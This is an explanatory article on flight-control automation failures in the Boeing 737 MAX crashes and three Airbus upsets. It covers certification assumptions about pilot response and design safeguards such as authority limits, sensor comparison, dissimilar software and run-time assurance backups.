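Pilots did not know about MCAS. In the month it raised the limit, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the NG. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. The FAA agreed. KNKT found that these discussions did not address the possibility of a false sensor reading triggering MCAS repeatedly.

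A separate coding fault disabled an alert that might have helped the pilots. Boeing required every MAX to display an AOA DISAGREE alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The supplier's software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought one, but Lion Air, the Indonesian airline involved in the first crash, had not. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

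### The crew that stopped it

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043.

The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until landing 96 minutes later. The captain held the nose at 15 degrees and kept take-off thrust. He compared the displays, found that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to trim nose-down. A third Lion Air pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim.

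The captain then noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser and moved the cut-out switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, and the nose-down trim returned almost at once. He switched the motor off again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

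The crew, who did not know that MCAS existed, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to reach this solution, according to KNKT. The captain was not flying and could watch the trim wheel, and the third pilot was watching the flight path, while the first officer's trimming kept the aircraft controllable. The certification assumption included none of this delay, and a crew of two might have taken longer.

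The captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light to the engineers in Jakarta. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the cut-out switches, which the crew had returned to normal after landing. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines to the instruments and cleared the aircraft to fly. The next crew took off with the same faulty sensor, and the information that would have helped them most, that the cut-out switches had stopped the runaway trim, had not been passed on.

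### Lion Air flight 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning, with the stick shaker active from take-off. At 06:21:37 the captain, who was flying, asked the first officer for the memory items for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond. He later had trouble finding the checklist and did not start reading it until 06:25:17.

The flaps first retracted fully at 06:22:33, and the trim ran nose-down for 10 seconds. The captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds, faster than the three seconds Boeing had assumed, but used the trim switches only after the trim had stopped. He then asked for the flaps to be extended again. This happened to disable MCAS, and the aircraft flew for about two minutes with the flaps extended. Nobody on board knew why the problem had eased, and the crew retracted the flaps again without any discussion on the voice recorder.

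From 06:25:27, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered each activation with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Once, MCAS ran for six seconds and the captain trimmed for eight seconds to undo it. He did not tell the first officer how much he was trimming before asking him to take control at 06:30:48.

On the 737's trim scale, one unit is one degree of stabiliser movement and zero is fully nose-down. The captain had mostly kept the reading above 5. KNKT's flight data give the first officer's last minute:

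| Time | MCAS trims nose-down for | First officer then trims nose-up for | Lowest trim reading | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not reported |
| 06:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The first officer trimmed the nose up for 10 seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed it down for 23 seconds. He eventually pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force but could not hold the nose up. US rules limit the short-term force that an aircraft may require of a pilot using both hands to 75 pounds. The aircraft hit the Java Sea just after 06:31:54, killing all 189 people on board.

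Neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser. Pilots trained for a runaway in which the stabiliser moves continuously. On this flight, it stopped whenever the captain trimmed and stayed still for five seconds afterwards. This resembled the movement that an older automatic trim function on the 737 might produce. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turn noisily, but the stick shaker may have drowned them out.

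### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker and several alerts activated, as they had on the Lion Air flights. Regulators had already ordered airlines to tell pilots how to stop uncommanded trim. The sequence below comes from the NTSB, except for the attempt to trim by hand.

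1. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain trimmed part of the way back.
2. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. The captain undid this second movement completely, but the rest of the first one remained.
3. The pilots discussed the cut-out switches and moved them. The stabiliser stopped, with the aircraft still out of trim.
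4. The pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. They tried to trim with the hand wheel and could not.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, somebody made two very short electric trim inputs, so the crew had evidently switched the motor back on.
6. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

The cut-out switches disconnected MCAS as intended, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel connected to it by cables. At high speed, air presses hard on a stabiliser that is out of position, and a raised elevator adds to the load the wheel must overcome. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the engines stayed at take-off thrust. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so accelerating from 250 to 340 knots would nearly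 double them.

The FAA later required Boeing to measure the forces needed to turn the trim wheel by hand, and accepted them as manageable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. This is reassuring if the crew cuts out the electric trim early and controls the aircraft's speed, but less so if they first have to work out what is happening while the aircraft accelerates.

The table shows how far each form of override got on the three flights.

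| Override | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column | Helped, but column became heavy | Failed in the last minute | Held the nose up until the last activation |
| Electric trim | Kept control until the cut-out | Worked for the captain; first officer used too little | Left the aircraft out of trim |
| Cut-out switches | Stopped MCAS | Not used | Stopped MCAS, but out of trim |
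| Trimming by hand | Worked | Not tried | Failed |
| Result | Landed | Crashed | Crashed after electric trim was back on |

### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB took part in both investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. Its 2019 report examined the certification process, which manufacturers were still using for new aircraft. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights had not responded as Boeing assumed they would, and that Boeing's assumptions took too little account of how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It also found that manufacturers had no standard method for testing such assumptions. The FAA and industry had made a similar complaint in a joint study in 2002.

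The NTSB's third finding was that aircraft should show pilots more clearly what to do first. The false sensor reading had caused a stall warning, conflicting speed and altitude readings and a heavy control column, but no alert identified the trim as the urgent problem. The NTSB compared this with Air France flight 447, whose crew could not connect a series of failure messages with blocked airspeed probes.

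NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations:

1. Require Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumes an immediate and correct response to an uncommanded control movement. Boeing should take all the accompanying alerts into account and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other airliners with US type certificates.
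3. Tell other countries' regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to check their own processes.
4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Change the rules and guidance so that manufacturers have to use those methods, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for systems that diagnose failures and show pilots the most important ones clearly.
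7. Require such systems on airliners.

The first five would make the assumption about how pilots respond more realistic, and the last two would make it easier for pilots to respond as assumed. None would limit how much a safety assessment may depend on the pilot.

### How much did the crews contribute?

KNKT criticised both the aircraft and the crew of flight 610. The first officer did not know the memory items, and his training records mentioned difficulty with aircraft handling. The captain did not explain the trim problem when he handed over control. But KNKT concluded that the design should not have allowed the situation to arise. Its report listed nine contributing factors, and *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises it as treating Boeing as the catalyst for an accident that also required other factors.

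Investigators disagreed much more sharply about flight 302. In December 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) published its *ET 302 B737 8MAX Accident Final Report*, which blamed "uncommanded" MCAS inputs. The French accident investigation agency, BEA (2023), reports that it and the NTSB received a draft in early 2021 and asked for a better analysis of the crew's performance. The changes did not satisfy them, so they asked the EAIB to append their comments to the report. The comments did not appear there, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own.

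In those comments, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the pilots to recover. In January 2023, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that Ethiopia had released the final report without letting the NTSB review it, a step that The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) describes as a breach of international rules.

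The NTSB also disputed two factual findings. Its investigators had concluded that the sensor's vane broke off after something hit it, most likely a bird, but the EAIB left out their evidence. They also called it misleading to say that crews had no MCAS documentation, since Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week, regulators required airlines to pass on instructions but not to give formal training.

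The NTSB's criticism of the crew is reasonable. The captain left the aircraft out of trim after the first MCAS activation, and neither pilot reduced thrust. When the pilots got electric trim back, they used it only briefly. At the rate recorded on flight 610, about 12 seconds of continuous nose-up trim would have undone a full MCAS movement. A crew that trimmed fully, then cut out the trim motor and reduced thrust, would very probably have survived.

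But the major rating required almost every crew to find a good response in time, so showing that one existed does not justify the rating. In the earlier example of runaway trim, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. If the failure rate for MCAS had been that low, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would have been about three in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the failure rate, but they are enough to rule out one that low. The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked and used the recommended switches, so better manuals alone would not have made the assumption safe.

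The NTSB's criticism of the crew in 2022 is therefore consistent with its criticism of Boeing's assumptions in 2019. The EAIB's account is weaker because it does not examine the crew's performance enough, and designers need to know exactly why pilots who used the right switches still lost control.

### The redesigned software

The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020 and set Boeing a stricter condition than before. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS.

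MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by about 21 degrees on one accident flight and about 59 degrees on the other, so the new software would have kept MCAS from moving the stabiliser on either flight.

MCAS can move the stabiliser nose-down only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. It cannot activate again until the angle has fallen, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.

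The old software limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement. The new software stops trimming before the stabiliser reaches a position where the pilot could no longer control the nose with the column alone.

If both sensors froze at the same high angle, MCAS would still move the stabiliser, but the limits on activation and position would allow only one movement, small enough for the pilot to counteract.

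Because the software has only two sensors to compare, it must disable MCAS whenever they disagree. Losing MCAS adds little danger, because airliners rarely enter the conditions where it matters, and tests by Boeing and the FAA showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules even without it. The original design accepted the much greater danger of MCAS activating when it should not, in order to keep a function that the aircraft could safely do without for the rest of a flight.

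During the redesign, Boeing and the FAA also found an extremely unlikely computer failure that could move the stabiliser uncontrollably and would have required the pilot to respond quickly. Boeing added a run-time monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous trim commands. Boeing also made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every MAX and revised or added eight emergency procedures. The FAA required simulator training for pilots.

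A single bad sensor can still set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts just after take-off. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), written by independent experts, found the new MCAS safe but asked Boeing to give the speed-disagreement alert a suitable priority so that busy pilots would know what to deal with first. This request was still open when the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again.

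## What happens when a fault acts before the crew can, or the software resists them?

The 737 MAX crews had minutes to respond, and their controls worked normally at first. Three Airbus crews had less time, less control, or both. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, the nose dropped and the captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds. On Lufthansa flight 1829 in 2014, flight-envelope protection pushed the nose down against the pilots' input. On JetBlue flight 1230 in 2025, the event lasted four or five seconds. All three aircraft landed safely, but the Qantas and JetBlue events injured more than 140 people in total.

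### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. Its three air data inertial reference units supplied the computers and displays with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending false values in short spikes. According to the ATSB, it was probably labelling the values of one measurement as another. The unit marked the false air data, including angle of attack, as valid.

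The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, caution messages filled the screen, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. He flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. None of the messages required urgent action or indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and lost 150 feet in that time. It then responded normally, and he levelled off after losing 690 feet in all. At 12:45:08 the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 47 minutes later.

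The first drop caused most of the harm. Recorders near the middle of the aircraft measured −0.8 g, so anyone without a seat belt fell towards the ceiling almost as fast as they would normally fall to the floor. At the back it was probably worse than −1.2 g. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

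### How two spikes got through

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, so one bad unit could do little harm. Angle of attack was an exception. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with checks to keep bad values out of it:

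1. The computer compared all three sensors 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computer stopped averaging and kept using its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the sensor was still astray after one second, the computer rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight and used sensor 3 instead.
4. If the sensor had recovered by then, the unit stayed in use. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, without checking it against sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.
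5. The computer then returned to normal averaging, in which the result could change only gradually.

These checks handled a single spike, a sensor stuck at a wrong value and most patterns of repeated spikes. They failed if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended.

Before the first drop, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the faulty unit was sending spikes of 50.6 degrees. One spike started the 1.2-second hold and ended within a second, so the computer did not reject the unit. Another spike was under way when the hold ended. The computer averaged 50.6 and 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, which would mean an imminent stall. The limit on how fast the average could change normally kept sudden errors out, but now it slowed the average's return to the true value. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement by simulating a second spike that lasted 0.4 seconds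 beyond the hold.

Envelope protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. A separate function, which counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and a high angle of attack, added another 6 degrees. The captain's stick had no effect on pitch while the false average stayed above the threshold, which lasted about 1.8 seconds in the first drop and about 2.8 seconds in the second.

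A larger error would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have made the computers switch to alternate law, which does not include the 4-degree protection. With a true angle of 2.3 degrees, any spike above about 58 degrees would have raised the average that far.

The second drop was milder because the aircraft did switch to alternate law during it. As on China Airlines flight 202, the command and monitoring channels in each computer were slightly out of sync, so they read the spikes at different times and calculated different elevator positions. These mismatches disqualified one computer after another from flying the aircraft in normal law, which in this case reduced the harm. The channels ran different software, but both versions followed the same specification and contained the fault.

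### Why Airbus had not found the fault

Airbus introduced the fault while correcting another one. The A330 and A340 at first used the A320's method of handling angle of attack. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the method and added the 1.2-second hold. It chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could manoeuvre on an old value, so the computer had to take a new one as soon as the hold ended.

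The safety assessment listed a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated it hazardous, but it did not cover the way this one happened. The only cause it identified was two air data units sending false angles at once, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The maker of the air data unit had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail.

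The unit had failed like this before, in September 2006 on the same aircraft, when it produced about half an hour of false warnings but did not affect the flight path. Technicians realigned and tested it, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. The ATSB thought there were good reasons not to investigate further, because single faults in redundant equipment are common and the airline had no sign of a deeper problem.

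According to the ATSB, the fault also stayed within the certification limits. It had caused one upset in 28 million flight hours, and the limits allow a hazardous condition up to once in 10 million. But by the same statistics that apply to reliability testing, a single event gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 6 million hours, which is too little to show that the fault met the limit.

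### Lufthansa flight 1829

Airbus had also considered the possibility of two false angle readings at once when it designed the A320. On 5 November 2014, an A321, a longer version of the A320, had two such readings while flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigators, gives the sequence of events.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
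| 07:56–07:57 | Sensors 1 and 2 stop moving during the climb |
| 08:03 | The captain sees the band that marks the protection threshold rising unusually fast on the speed display; the co-pilot climbs less steeply to gain speed |
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot, and soon the nose drops |
| About 08:04:40 | The co-pilot reports that the aircraft is hardly responding; the captain takes over and pulls the stick fully back |
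| 08:04:54 | The computers reject air data unit 3, the only one with a working sensor |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is level, 4,000 feet lower, with the stick held two-thirds back |
| 08:36 | On advice from the ground, the crew switch off unit 3, see no change and switch it on again |
| 08:52–08:57 | Technicians suggest that sensors 1 and 2 are frozen |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off unit 2, and the aircraft flies normally in alternate law |
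| 09:49 | The aircraft lands |

Airbus concluded that the two sensors had frozen at about 19,500 feet, where the outside air was −35°C. From then on the computers used an angle of 4.5 degrees, whatever the aircraft's actual angle was. This was harmless at first because the protection threshold was higher. But the threshold falls as the aircraft's speed rises relative to the speed of sound (its Mach number). By 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, so the computers responded as if the aircraft were too close to a stall.

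Two sensible actions made things worse. A pilot should gain speed when the margin above the stall seems to be shrinking, but more speed lowered the protection's angle-of-attack threshold further. The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot, normally the first override to try. This triggered the protection, which activates at the threshold in manual flight but a full degree above it with the autopilot on. If the aircraft had kept accelerating, leaving the autopilot on would only have postponed the problem.

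Once the protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack. At that moment, releasing the stick commanded 4.2 degrees and pulling it fully back commanded 5.8. The computers then moved the elevators to bring the measured angle to the commanded one. Because the measurement was stuck at 4.5, any command below 4.5 lowered the nose, and the computers kept lowering it because the aircraft's movement could not change the reading. To stay level, the pilots had to keep commanding roughly 4.5 degrees.

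That became harder as the aircraft gained speed in the descent, because the whole range from 4.2 to 5.8 degrees moved down. At Mach 0.79, commanding 4.5 degrees took two-thirds of the stick's travel. If the range was still 1.6 degrees wide and the stick's scale is linear, pulling fully back would have commanded only about 5.0 degrees. At a high enough speed, even full back stick would have been too little. A month later, Airbus warned airlines that in such a case the nose could keep dropping with the stick fully back.

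The pilots could not trim the force away either, because the protection also limits nose-up trim. Somebody had to hold the stick back for almost an hour.

The two frozen sensors agreed with each other, so the computers treated the healthy one as faulty. A failure message also pointed to sensor 3, and the technicians first suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11, but nobody told the crew that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen until 41 minutes later. Switching off unit 2 then worked because the computers had already rejected unit 3. With only unit 1 left, they had to switch from normal law to alternate law, which does not include this protection.

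The assessment had called two false angle-of-attack readings at once extremely improbable, which is reasonable if their causes are independent. But all three sensors are exposed to the same cold, wet air. In November 2008, a month after Qantas 72, an A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, with two of its sensors jammed. According to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010), technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and the water inside them froze. The crew were improvising a series of flight checks and did not notice the jammed sensors.

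The Lufthansa case was harder to dismiss as a maintenance mistake than Perpignan, because the sensors' manufacturer examined all three and found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. When the BFU published its interim report, it was still collecting airline data to work out how often sensors stick. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a summary of the case for pilots and safety staff, lists a design fault by the manufacturer as a contributing factor.

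### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. According to a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, this lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The NTSB's account, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports, puts the loss of height at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. A steady descent of 100 feet in four or five seconds would hardly lift anyone out of a seat, so there was probably a short, sharp jolt. The crew diverted to Tampa.

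The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and according to the BEA notice, the drop probably came while control was passing from one to the other. In a preliminary assessment, Airbus found a concern with the design of the ELAC software, which the NTSB describes as a possible contributing factor. By August 2026 the NTSB had published a factual report but no final report or probable cause.

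On 28 November 2025, EASA and the FAA issued emergency airworthiness directives against version L104 of the ELAC software. Airlines had to go back to version L103+ before the next flight, though they could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, and the FAA estimated that about 550 of them might need the change, at three hours' work each. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were affected, and fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre.

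This was a drastic response to a loss of 100 feet of altitude, made because regulators worried about what the same malfunction might do next time. According to the FAA, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits and cause the loss of the aircraft.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 and identifies the affected computers by part number. Airlines may now install later approved versions as well as L103+, and they had seven days from 22 July to amend their flight manuals. EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. It does not explain what was different about L104 or how testing missed the problem.

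### Was it the Sun?

Airbus says radiation corrupted data in the computer. A high-energy particle that passes through a memory chip can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset. One flipped bit can turn the number 4 into 36. The flip usually doesn't damage the chip, so investigators may find nothing afterwards.

The Belgian SIDC's article *Single Event Upset* reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real flight computers and ruled out all but radiation. The case for radiation therefore depends on how complete Airbus's list of causes was.

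Airbus said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight control data. Most of the space-weather experts whose views the SIDC reports doubt that the Sun was to blame on this flight. Solar particles with enough energy usually arrive in bursts after large flares, and no such burst was in progress on 30 October. These experts think the cause was more likely a cosmic ray, a particle from the background radiation that constantly reaches Earth. Their case seems stronger, though nobody has direct evidence of either cause.

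Forecasters can watch for solar storms, and airlines could in principle avoid the worst of them, but an airliner cannot avoid cosmic rays. On 11 November 2025, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. Researchers estimated that upsets in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an upset about every 17 hours. If upsets are proportional to the radiation dose, the same computer would have one about every 170 hours on an ordinary day.

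These are rough figures, since chips differ greatly and many have error correction. But they suggest that flight software has to survive flipped bits routinely. The flipped bit would then be an error, and the fault would be whatever allowed it to move the elevators. Testing could easily miss such a fault, because one megabyte contains about eight million bits, and any of them can flip at any point in a calculation.

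The affected aircraft were still using L104 during the November storm, yet EASA's July directive mentions only the JetBlue event. This is only slight evidence against the Sun as the main danger, because a full day at ten times the normal radiation equals just ten ordinary days of exposure.

The ATSB did not have enough evidence to decide whether a particle strike triggered the fault on Qantas 72, though it judged other triggers unlikely, including a software bug, temperature and electromagnetic interference. The SIDC article, which contrasts the flight with JetBlue 1230, is wrong to say that investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. The central processors of the two units known to have produced spikes had no error correction, which the manufacturer included in later units. In 2011 the ATSB pointed out that no certification requirement dealt specifically with particle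 strikes.

### What could the crews have prevented?

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of trouble before the drop | Two minutes of warnings, none about flight controls | A band rising on the speed display | None reported |
| Time without normal pitch control | About 1.8 s, then 2.8 s | 55 minutes | 4–5 s, on autopilot |
| Prevention under existing procedures | None | None | None |
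| Prevention under later procedures | Switch off one air data unit | Switch off two air data units | None |
| What the crew could limit | Height lost, later injuries | Height lost | Later injuries |

The Qantas crew could have prevented the first drop only by switching off the air data part of unit 1. No message or checklist included this step, and the ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect the crew to take it. Even with help from the ground, they did not find this solution. Half an hour after the failure began, the airline's engineers told them that the messages all seemed to involve unit 1, but recommended no action at that stage.

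Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching the unit off. On 27 December 2008 another Qantas A330 had the same failure. Its crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds, and the flight path was unaffected. On flight 72 the same response time would have left a minute and a half to spare, but that crew had two minutes only by luck, since spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have come in the first few seconds. Airbus later fixed the fault itself by removing the hold from the software.

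Once the nose had dropped, the captain could only limit the consequences. He pulled back promptly and by the right amount. A harder pull would have made the recovery more violent for people already thrown about the cabin. Turning on the seat-belt sign when the warnings began might have protected many of them, but the crew had no reason to expect the aircraft to pitch down.

The Lufthansa crew were in a similar position, with more time. Switching off two air data units when the band began to rise would have prevented the descent, and doing so at any later point would have restored normal handling. In December 2014 EASA made this an emergency procedure and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. Until then, pilots would have had to work out from a moving band that two sensors had frozen and that the computers would use their readings over the third sensor's. This crew could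 still stop the descent by pulling back hard enough, because they had the height to do it.

The crew of JetBlue 1230 could not have prevented the drop and could have done almost nothing to limit it, because it was over, or nearly so, within the four seconds that autopilot tests in cruise allow for a pilot's response. Disconnecting the autopilot would have removed the function that was correcting the drop and left the ELACs in control of the elevators. If the movement had been large enough to break the aircraft, the pilots could not have saved it, however skilled they were.

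A soft limit, which a pilot can overpower, would have helped the Lufthansa crew greatly. It would have gained the Qantas captain only about two seconds in the first drop and three in the second. It would have made no difference on JetBlue 1230, where no pilot was pulling against a limit. To stop faults as fast as these, something in the aircraft has to check the command before the elevators move.

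## Which designs contain a fault without waiting for the pilot?

A design can contain a fault much faster than a pilot could if it limits how far software may move a control surface, compares sensors or computers, or hands control to a simpler backup. These protections work only if the fault does not affect them too.

### Limits on how far and how fast

An authority limit caps the movement that a function can command, whatever its software calculates. In the earlier example of runaway trim, the stabiliser moved at 0.25 degrees per second and the elevators could balance up to 5 degrees of unwanted tilt. If a separate limiter stops the automatic trim 2 degrees from where it started, the runaway ends after eight seconds, and the pilot can still hold the nose up, however late they respond. A rate limit gives the pilot more time by slowing the movement, so at half the speed the same 2 degrees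 would take 16 seconds.

The limit on each movement also applies when the software is working correctly, so it has to be wide enough for the function to do its job. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees for this reason. The limit also doesn't help much if the function can activate repeatedly, as MCAS could.

An automated function can also send its commands through another system that limits them. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose this for a system that steers light aircraft away from terrain. The terrain-avoidance system would send its commands to a certified autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates. A badly wrong command would then produce an ordinary manoeuvre in the wrong direction, which is much less dangerous than a violent one unless the aircraft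 is close to the ground.

An aircraft's response can slightly exceed a limit placed on its commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) capped the load factor that a pilot could command in a modified F-16 at 4 g. When the pilot tried to pull much more, the measured load exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because the aircraft lags slightly behind its commands. Designers therefore have to leave a margin between the cap and the load that would cause damage.

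### Comparing sensors and computers

Comparing independent sensors can remove a false reading before any software acts on it. The comparison fails when one cause affects several sensors, as on Lufthansa flight 1829, and it can't catch a fault in the software that uses the readings. Ashmore and colleagues consider whether identical programs would fail together less often if each had its own sensors. Separate sensors help if a particular pattern of data triggers the fault. But healthy sensors on one aircraft give nearly the same readings, so a program that fails at Mach 1 or at the equator will fail in every computer at once.

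Paired command and monitor channels catch errors that arise inside a computer. On the A320, a flight control computer isolates itself if the orders from its two channels differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Another computer that is already running then takes over. A single computer is enough to control the aircraft.

The outputs of healthy channels never match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and small or brief errors can get through. If the outputs had to differ for a tenth of a second before the computer disconnected, and the elevator moved at 30 degrees per second (illustrative figures), a false command could move the elevator 3 degrees first. A stricter comparison would disconnect more healthy computers, and China Airlines flight 202 lost all three of its primary computers this way. The comparison also can't catch a fault if both channels follow the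 same wrong requirement, as on Qantas flight 72.

Dissimilar hardware and software are meant to keep one defect from affecting every computer. The A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors. Each type has different software in its two channels, which makes four programs in all. In the fleet's first 1.5 million flight hours, one aircraft lost both computers of one type after its air conditioning failed, because they contained parts that could not withstand the heat. The computers of the other type took over.

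Dissimilar hardware worked in that case, but dissimilar software is harder to achieve. Each of the Boeing 777's three primary flight computers has three lanes, with processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Separate teams wrote the software for the lanes. But on the earlier Boeing project that led to this design, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The lanes differ mostly in their processors and in their compilers, which translate the program for each processor.

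*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, describes design diversity as the nuclear industry's established defence against faults common to every copy of a program. Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two airliners that nobody should rely on diversity to protect against such faults. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed together far too often, fits their view better. Diversity is still worth having against defects in a processor or compiler, and against some coding mistakes.

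A computer can also check whether a single answer is acceptable, instead of comparing two. In a recovery block, the program saves its state, runs one version of a calculation and tests the output. If the output fails, the program restores the saved state and tries another version. Ashmore and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with a naval command and control system in which recovery blocks dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. Restoring a flight computer's memory doesn't return the aircraft to where it was, so the check has to come early enough for the second version to recover from whatever the first has already done.

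### A simple backup for a complex controller

Run-time assurance is designed to contain a fault without waiting for the pilot. In normal conditions, a complex controller flies the aircraft, and it may be too complicated to verify fully. Engineers thoroughly verify a much simpler backup controller that can keep the aircraft safe. A run-time monitor watches the aircraft's state and switches control to the backup before the complex controller can take the aircraft somewhere unsafe.

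The backup can do a simpler job than the main controller, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. For example, the main controller might plan a fuel-saving descent around weather and traffic, while the backup only levels the wings and holds altitude. N-version programming instead requires every version to solve the whole problem, so the versions are about equally complicated.

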